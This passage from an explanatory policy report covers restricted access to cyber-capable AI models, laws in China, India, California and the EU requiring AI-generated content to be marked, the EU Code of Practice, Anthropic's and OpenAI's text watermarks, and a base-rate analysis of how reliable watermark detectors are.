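Small organisations and individual volunteers can have trouble qualifying for access. Glasswing began with companies that maintain critical software. This order is sensible if the aim is to protect as many people as possible with a few licences, because one repair to a widely used program helps all its users. But a volunteer who maintains a small component may have no employer to vouch for them and no legal department to complete an application. OpenAI's individual verification helps such volunteers. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that secure open-source software and is putting Mythos into other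 companies' security products. Both of Anthropic's measures let more people benefit from the model's results, but those people don't choose which software is scanned first.

The opposite worry is that access is already too wide. An employee of a legitimate security company can pass the check with truthful information and then attack a former client. In the earlier invented example, ten of 100 malicious requests came from verified users, and at a more permissive tier each of those requests may do more harm. Logging makes malicious verified users easier to catch, and knowing their name is on the account may deter them, but neither helps much against a foreign intelligence service. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* also reported doubts among security experts about whether even the public model's guardrails would be enough.

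### How long the restriction lasts

Open models will remove the need to apply for verified access. In February, OpenAI expected many models with strong cyber capabilities, including some with open weights, to be widely available soon. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of open ones. Moonshot AI has published earlier Kimi K2 models for anyone to download. In Anthropic's June tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, but those were simple flaws, so the result does not show that Kimi could match Mythos on difficult ones.

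A delay of some months still helps if defenders use it to find and repair flaws. The web browser Firefox is a favourable case. Its maker, Mozilla, worked with Anthropic throughout the year, and Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead says each round of scanning left fewer and subtler bugs to find. An attacker who later gets a model as good as this year's will find many of the flaws already repaired. But Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1, so a year of work with the best tools had not come close to finding all the flaws.

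Most software has had far less attention than this, and many organisations take months to install a patch. The delay helps them only if someone else does the scanning and the updates arrive automatically. Defenders can do less with the delay in biology, because a vaccine or a better ventilation system takes far longer to produce than a software patch, and they cannot prepare for a pathogen by listing its flaws in advance. A short lead over open models therefore protects less against biological attacks, although an attacker would also need materials and laboratory skill that a downloaded model cannot provide.

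## 2025 to 2026: marking becomes a legal duty

Verified access suits a few capabilities that most people never need, but anyone can still ask a model for a letter, a picture or a voice. Governments have turned to marking for this kind of content. Companies had a commercial reason not to mark their output. OpenAI, for example, feared that customers would leave for a competitor without a watermark. A law that binds every provider in a market removes much of that reason. Such laws took effect in China, India, California and the European Union between September 2025 and August 2026.

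### China, India and California

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content have applied since 1 September 2025. A company that offers a generator must put a visible or audible label on content, including text, that could mislead the public. It must also record in the file's metadata that the content is synthetic and which company made it. The rules encourage watermarks but do not require them.

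Chinese platforms must check posts for this metadata and label a post as AI-generated if they find it. If they don't find it but the user says the content is synthetic, they label the post as possibly AI-generated. If they find no metadata and the user declares nothing, but they detect traces of generation themselves, they label it as suspected AI-generated content. Users can ask a generator for a copy without the visible label, but they must then label it themselves. This leaves film-makers and advertisers some freedom, though the company must record who made the request and keep that record for at least six months.

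India amended its rules for online services in February 2026. The new duties cover realistic synthetic audio, images and video, but not text or routine editing such as colour correction. Services that make such content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed a permanent identifier. The largest social networks must ask uploaders whether a file is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools and label synthetic files. An earlier draft required the label to cover at least a tenth of the picture, but the government dropped that requirement.

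California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024. An amendment the next year moved the start to 2 August 2026 and extended the law beyond generators. Generator providers with more than a million monthly users must put a hidden disclosure in synthetic images, video and audio, let users add a visible label, and give the public a free detection tool. From 2027, large platforms must show people the provenance data they find in a file, and websites that host models for download must not knowingly offer a generator that omits the required disclosures. From 2028, camera makers must let owners attach a provenance record to genuine pictures. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation.

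| | Start | Generator's duty | Platform's duty | Plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | September 2025 | Visible label and metadata | Read metadata and label posts | Covered |
| India | February 2026 | Visible label and identifier | Ask uploaders, check and label | Not covered |
| California | August 2026 | Hidden mark, optional label, public detector | Show provenance data from 2027 | Not covered |
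| EU | August 2026 | Machine-readable mark and a way to detect it | None in the marking article | Covered |

The platform column matters because platforms ignored or removed many of the marks in Indicator's audits and The Washington Post's test. The EU's marking rules cover only the companies that make and publish synthetic content, while the Digital Services Act regulates platforms separately.

### Article 50 of the AI Act

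EU law requires providers, the companies that put generative systems on the market, to mark their systems' output so that machines can detect it. It also requires deployers, those who use the systems professionally, to tell people when certain kinds of content are synthetic.

Suppose an advertising agency generates a realistic picture of a famous bridge collapsing. The company that provides the image generator must mark the file. The agency must label the picture for viewers, because the Act's definition of a deepfake includes images of places and events as well as people if they would falsely appear authentic. Someone who makes the same picture at home for fun has no duty to label it.

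The provider's duty does not apply where the system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially change the user's input. When a deepfake is part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous" work, the deployer can disclose it in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Both duties have exceptions for criminal investigations.

Deployers have to label text only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. Even then, they need no label if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. A newspaper that checks an AI-drafted article can therefore publish it without a label, while a site that publishes the same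 draft automatically has to label it. This distinction is sensible because readers in Altay and Gilardi's experiments took "AI-generated" to mean fully automated. However, it also gives unscrupulous sites a reason to pass off a cursory check as a review. Most advertising copy and letters to clients fall outside the rule because the EU's list of public-interest topics does not automatically include them, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

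The Act requires a provider's marks to be reliable, effective, robust and interoperable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. This qualification limits how good the marks must be, but providers must mark their output regardless. Souverain found no family of text watermarks that met all four requirements, so without the qualification providers could hardly offer text generators in the EU. Under the qualification, a watermark that disappears when someone paraphrases the text can still be lawful until a better one becomes available at a reasonable cost.

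Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which also introduced the ban on intimate-image systems, gave providers until 2 December to mark the output of systems already on the market. A company that breaks Article 50 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, less than half the limit for breaking that ban.

### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify how to mark a file. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) offers companies a recognised way to show that they comply. Six independent experts led its drafting. Signing the Code is voluntary and does not conclusively prove compliance.

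The Code asks providers to mark images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs with both signed metadata, such as a C2PA record, and an imperceptible watermark. Providers may also keep fingerprints or a log of their outputs, but these are not enough by themselves. Text copied from a chat window cannot carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough for it.

Text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, needs no watermark. The drafters expect to lower this limit as methods improve. The exemption covers many phishing emails and social media comments. A detector would rarely find a watermark in a single text this short, but a provider that uses the exemption also gives up the chance to find one by testing many comments together.

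Signatories must test their marks against ordinary changes such as compression, screenshots, paraphrasing and translation, and against deliberate removal and forgery. They must also demonstrate "low error rates". Because the Code sets no figure for these and lets companies use their own tests until accepted benchmarks exist, a regulator will have trouble showing that a watermark is too weak.

Signatories' usage policies must forbid customers from deliberately removing metadata marks. For an open-source model, a note in the documentation is enough. Neither measure will do much to deter fraudsters, but signatories also promise not to offer or advertise tools for getting round the marks, which affects companies with something to lose.

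Detection has to be free, although small providers may charge heavy users. It also has to be open to the public if the public may see the content. Plain text is again an exception because text detectors are less reliable. Until better methods are available, a provider may limit these detectors to experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, journalists, researchers and schools.

A separate part of the Code covers deployers' labels, which must show the letters "AI" and be noticeable without any action from the viewer. A synthetic voice recording must start with a short spoken notice. YouTube's notice on the Post's test video would not meet this standard, because viewers had to open the description to see it. But the duty to label falls on whoever published the video, and the Code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata and offer labelling tools.

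### Who signed

By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 signed the providers' part and 219 signed the deployers' part, so 56 signed both. The signatories of the providers' part include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, whose image models other companies often use.

The list of signatories does not include xAI, Amazon, Apple, Midjourney, Stability AI or Hugging Face, but this does not show that they refused to sign. Article 50 still binds any of them that provides a generative system in the EU, and they can show that they comply in other ways. A regulator can check signatories against the commitments they accepted, but has to start from the Act's general wording for other companies. The lack of such commitments from xAI is a real loss, given what happened with Grok's image editing.

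Google had the least to change, since Gemini already used SynthID for text. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google had also published versions of the text watermark for models that people run with Hugging Face's software, and that Meta was applying C2PA metadata to synthetic media. In March, platforms had missed some of Meta's images because Meta marked them with a different kind of metadata. Mistral committed to watermarking text when it signed, but its signature does not show whether the watermark is in place yet or how well it works.

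Open models remain the largest gap. The AI Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not extend to Article 50, so a company that offers a chatbot built on an open model must mark its output. But the duty falls on providers of systems, and a developer that publishes only weights supplies just part of a system. The Code encourages such developers to build in a watermark, but anyone who runs the model can leave Google's watermarking software switched off. California's rule for websites that host models may do more when it takes effect in 2027, though it will not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

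### Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic and OpenAI both began to watermark text because of Article 50, and made different choices about where to do it.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A version of SynthID-Text | textGrain, its own system |
| Chatbot and coding agent | Marked worldwide | Marked for eligible EU users |
| Developers using the API | Marked, with no way to turn it off | Marked only if the customer asks |
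| Text detector | Private preview for eligible organisations | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says the company watermarks text worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region. The company may change this later. It started with models launched from 2 August, then added older ones, going back to Claude Opus 3. On six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks words.

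OpenAI announced textGrain on 5 October. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the company wants to learn from the regional launch and has not said whether it will make the watermark a global default. OpenAI is keeping the watermark optional for API customers. A business that builds a chatbot with the API and sells it in the EU is the chatbot's provider, so the business has the legal duty to mark. Outside the EU, customers can leave the watermark off.

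Limiting marking by region fits a law about products sold in Europe better than it fits the problem the law addresses, because a propagandist in another country can use ChatGPT to write unmarked posts for European readers. Anthropic's choice covers that case, but it also means marking the work of customers whose governments have not required it.

Neither watermark identifies the user. A detector for Claude's mark can only estimate the likelihood that Claude chose some of the words. OpenAI's detector reports whether it finds an OpenAI watermark and doesn't reveal prompts or conversations.

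### How far to trust an alarm

OpenAI has published some error rates for its text watermark detector. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that when OpenAI set the detector to flag 1% of unmarked text by mistake, it found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages. These passages were about psychology, a subject that gives the model plenty of choice between words. Detection rates were substantially lower for mathematics.

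After a quarter of the words had changed, or fewer than 40 in a 150-word passage, detection fell to 17%. A fall of this size is plausible. A detector set for 1% false positives flags texts that score at least about 2.3 standard deviations above chance, and to catch 80% of marked texts, their average score has to be about 3.2. If each mark depended on two earlier words, random changes to a quarter of the words would cut the average to about 1.3, and the detector would catch about 16%. Longer texts should withstand the same editing better, so the 17% figure shouldn't be applied to a long essay.

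An alarm's reliability depends on the share of texts that carry the mark. The table applies OpenAI's rates to 10,000 texts.

| Marked texts caught | Share of texts marked | Real alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 800 | 90 | 90% |
| 80% | 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 17% | 10% | 170 | 90 | 65% |
| 17% | 1% | 17 | 99 | 15% |

Longer passages alone improve the second row only slightly. With 95% detection, 49% of the alarms would be right instead of 45%. A stricter threshold helps much more. By the same rough calculation, a detector set for 0.1% false positives would still catch about 81% of 400-token passages, and about 89% of its alarms would be right. A school that checks only long essays could use such a threshold, and it should, because a 1% false positive rate would produce about ten false accusations per thousand essays by students who never used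 AI.

Even a correct detection shows only that the model generated some of the words. A teacher cannot tell from it whether the student asked the model to write an essay or to translate one.

### Why a missing mark proves nothing

Suppose that 30% of the texts a teacher receives are machine-written, but only a third of those come from a model whose mark the teacher can check. Of 10,000 texts, 1,000 carry the mark, 2,000 are machine-written without it, and 7,000 are written by people. A detector that catches 80% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest finds no mark in 9,110 texts, of which 2,180 are machine-written. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a text is machine-written from 30% to 24%. If students' edits reduce detection to 17%, a clean result lowers it only to about 29%.

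A mark can also be missing for many innocent reasons. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* mentions passages that are too short, text that someone has edited or mixed with other writing, and output from models that did not yet have a watermark. Code and factual answers may carry too little of the watermark to detect. Treating unmarked text as human-written is the same mistake as trusting a picture because it has no label.

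### One key for each provider

A watermark detector works only with the right key, and every provider has its own. Anthropic's detector, for example, cannot recognise text from ChatGPT. Someone who doesn't know which model wrote a suspicious letter therefore has to qualify for access to every provider's detector and try each one.

Running all the detectors also produces more false alarms. If ten detectors each flag 1% of unmarked texts, and their errors are unrelated, about 9.6% of unmarked texts will set off at least one. If 10% of all texts are marked and 80% of those are detected, fewer than half of the flagged texts would carry a mark. To bring the combined false positive rate back to 1%, each detector's own rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Detection of 200-token passages would then drop from 80% to roughly 53%.

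The Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, and offers several ways to do so. They can adopt a standard way of sending a text to the right detectors and reading the answers, or build a shared detector that any signatory can join. They can also add a signpost, a mark that anyone can read and that shows which detector to use. For images, this could be a second, simpler watermark. A signpost avoids most of the extra false alarms, because a checker needs to run only one detector. But a mark that everyone can read is easier to find and remove, and once it is gone the checker has to try every detector. In text, the signpost and the main watermark would also have to share the same limited choice of words.

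A shared detector seems the better solution for text because it could set one threshold for all the keys together and report one result. But providers compete with one another, and they would have to trust the detector's operator with their keys, or at least answer its queries quickly.

### Honest users and determined ones

People who want to deceive can remove a watermark by editing the text or paraphrasing it with another model, or avoid it by using a model that doesn't add one, while an office worker who pastes in Claude's summary leaves it intact. Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes the watermark and adds that it is then arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. That is a fair point when a person replaces every word, but not when a second model does the rewriting, because the text is still machine-made.

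Much misuse is careless, and marks can catch it. Most of the cases that Marchal and colleagues collected took little expertise, and some propagandists will paste a model's output unedited. More careful people will have to do some extra work to avoid detection. The size of each group is unknown, but the careless share will probably shrink as people learn about the marks. Gartner analysts quoted in Information Age expect that passing off AI text as human writing will become harder, but also that more employees may turn to AI tools their employers have not approved. Using those tools would move some honest users to models with weaker safeguards.

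A person's own writing can also end up watermarked. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate a release could give it an AI signature. Anthropic replies that the watermark applies only to the words Claude chooses, so light proofreading may leave too little to detect. In the earlier example of a green-list watermark, 65% of marked words were green, against 50% by chance. At those rates, if the model replaces 30 words in a 600-word release, the expected score is about 0.4 standard deviations above chance, too low for a sensible detector to flag. If it translates the whole release, the expected score is about 7.3.

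So the reply holds for spelling and grammar but not for translation. Someone who writes a report in Polish and has Claude translate it into English did all the thinking, but the English text will be marked as strongly as one Claude invented. This most affects people who work in a second language. An employer or teacher who treats the mark as proof of cheating would misjudge them, and they could not easily check the text before handing it in.

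Some writers object to the watermark itself. 404 Media criticises Anthropic for treating different words as equally good in prose while insisting on exact output in code, and notes that the people who judged the quality were data scientists or users of AI tools, not people who care about writing. A thumbs-up button is indeed a poor test of style, but the model already chose between such words at random before it had a watermark, so the complaint applies more to letting a model write the text than to marking it.

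The restriction on detectors is harder to defend. The law is supposed to help people recognise synthetic content, but most readers of synthetic text cannot check it for a mark. OpenAI cites the risk of missed marks and false alarms, and the figures above support this concern, because people unfamiliar with base rates would make many false accusations using a public tool. A public detector would also help people remove the mark. Both problems are real, but the restriction leaves a small business that receives a doubtful letter unable to check it.

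People can already buy detectors that need no key and look for typical features of machine-written text, whichever model wrote it. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four of them on a large collection of human and machine-written text. The best, a commercial tool called Pangram, had false positive and false negative rates near zero. It largely kept its accuracy on passages under 50 words and on text run through a tool that disguises machine writing. Aaronson had expected classifiers to get worse as models improved, but by August 2025 this had not happened to Pangram.

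On these results, Pangram did better without a key than OpenAI's detector does with one, although the two tests used different texts. But in June 2026 the drafters of the Code judged that methods that work without marks were not yet mature enough to meet the Act's requirements. A classifier's error rates are measured on particular texts, and may be higher for kinds of writers or new models that the test left out. A watermark's false positive rate follows from the key, whatever the writer's style. Because the two methods make different kinds of mistakes, a teacher can be more confident when they agree, but a student who wrote an essay in Polish and translated it with Claude could still be flagged by both.
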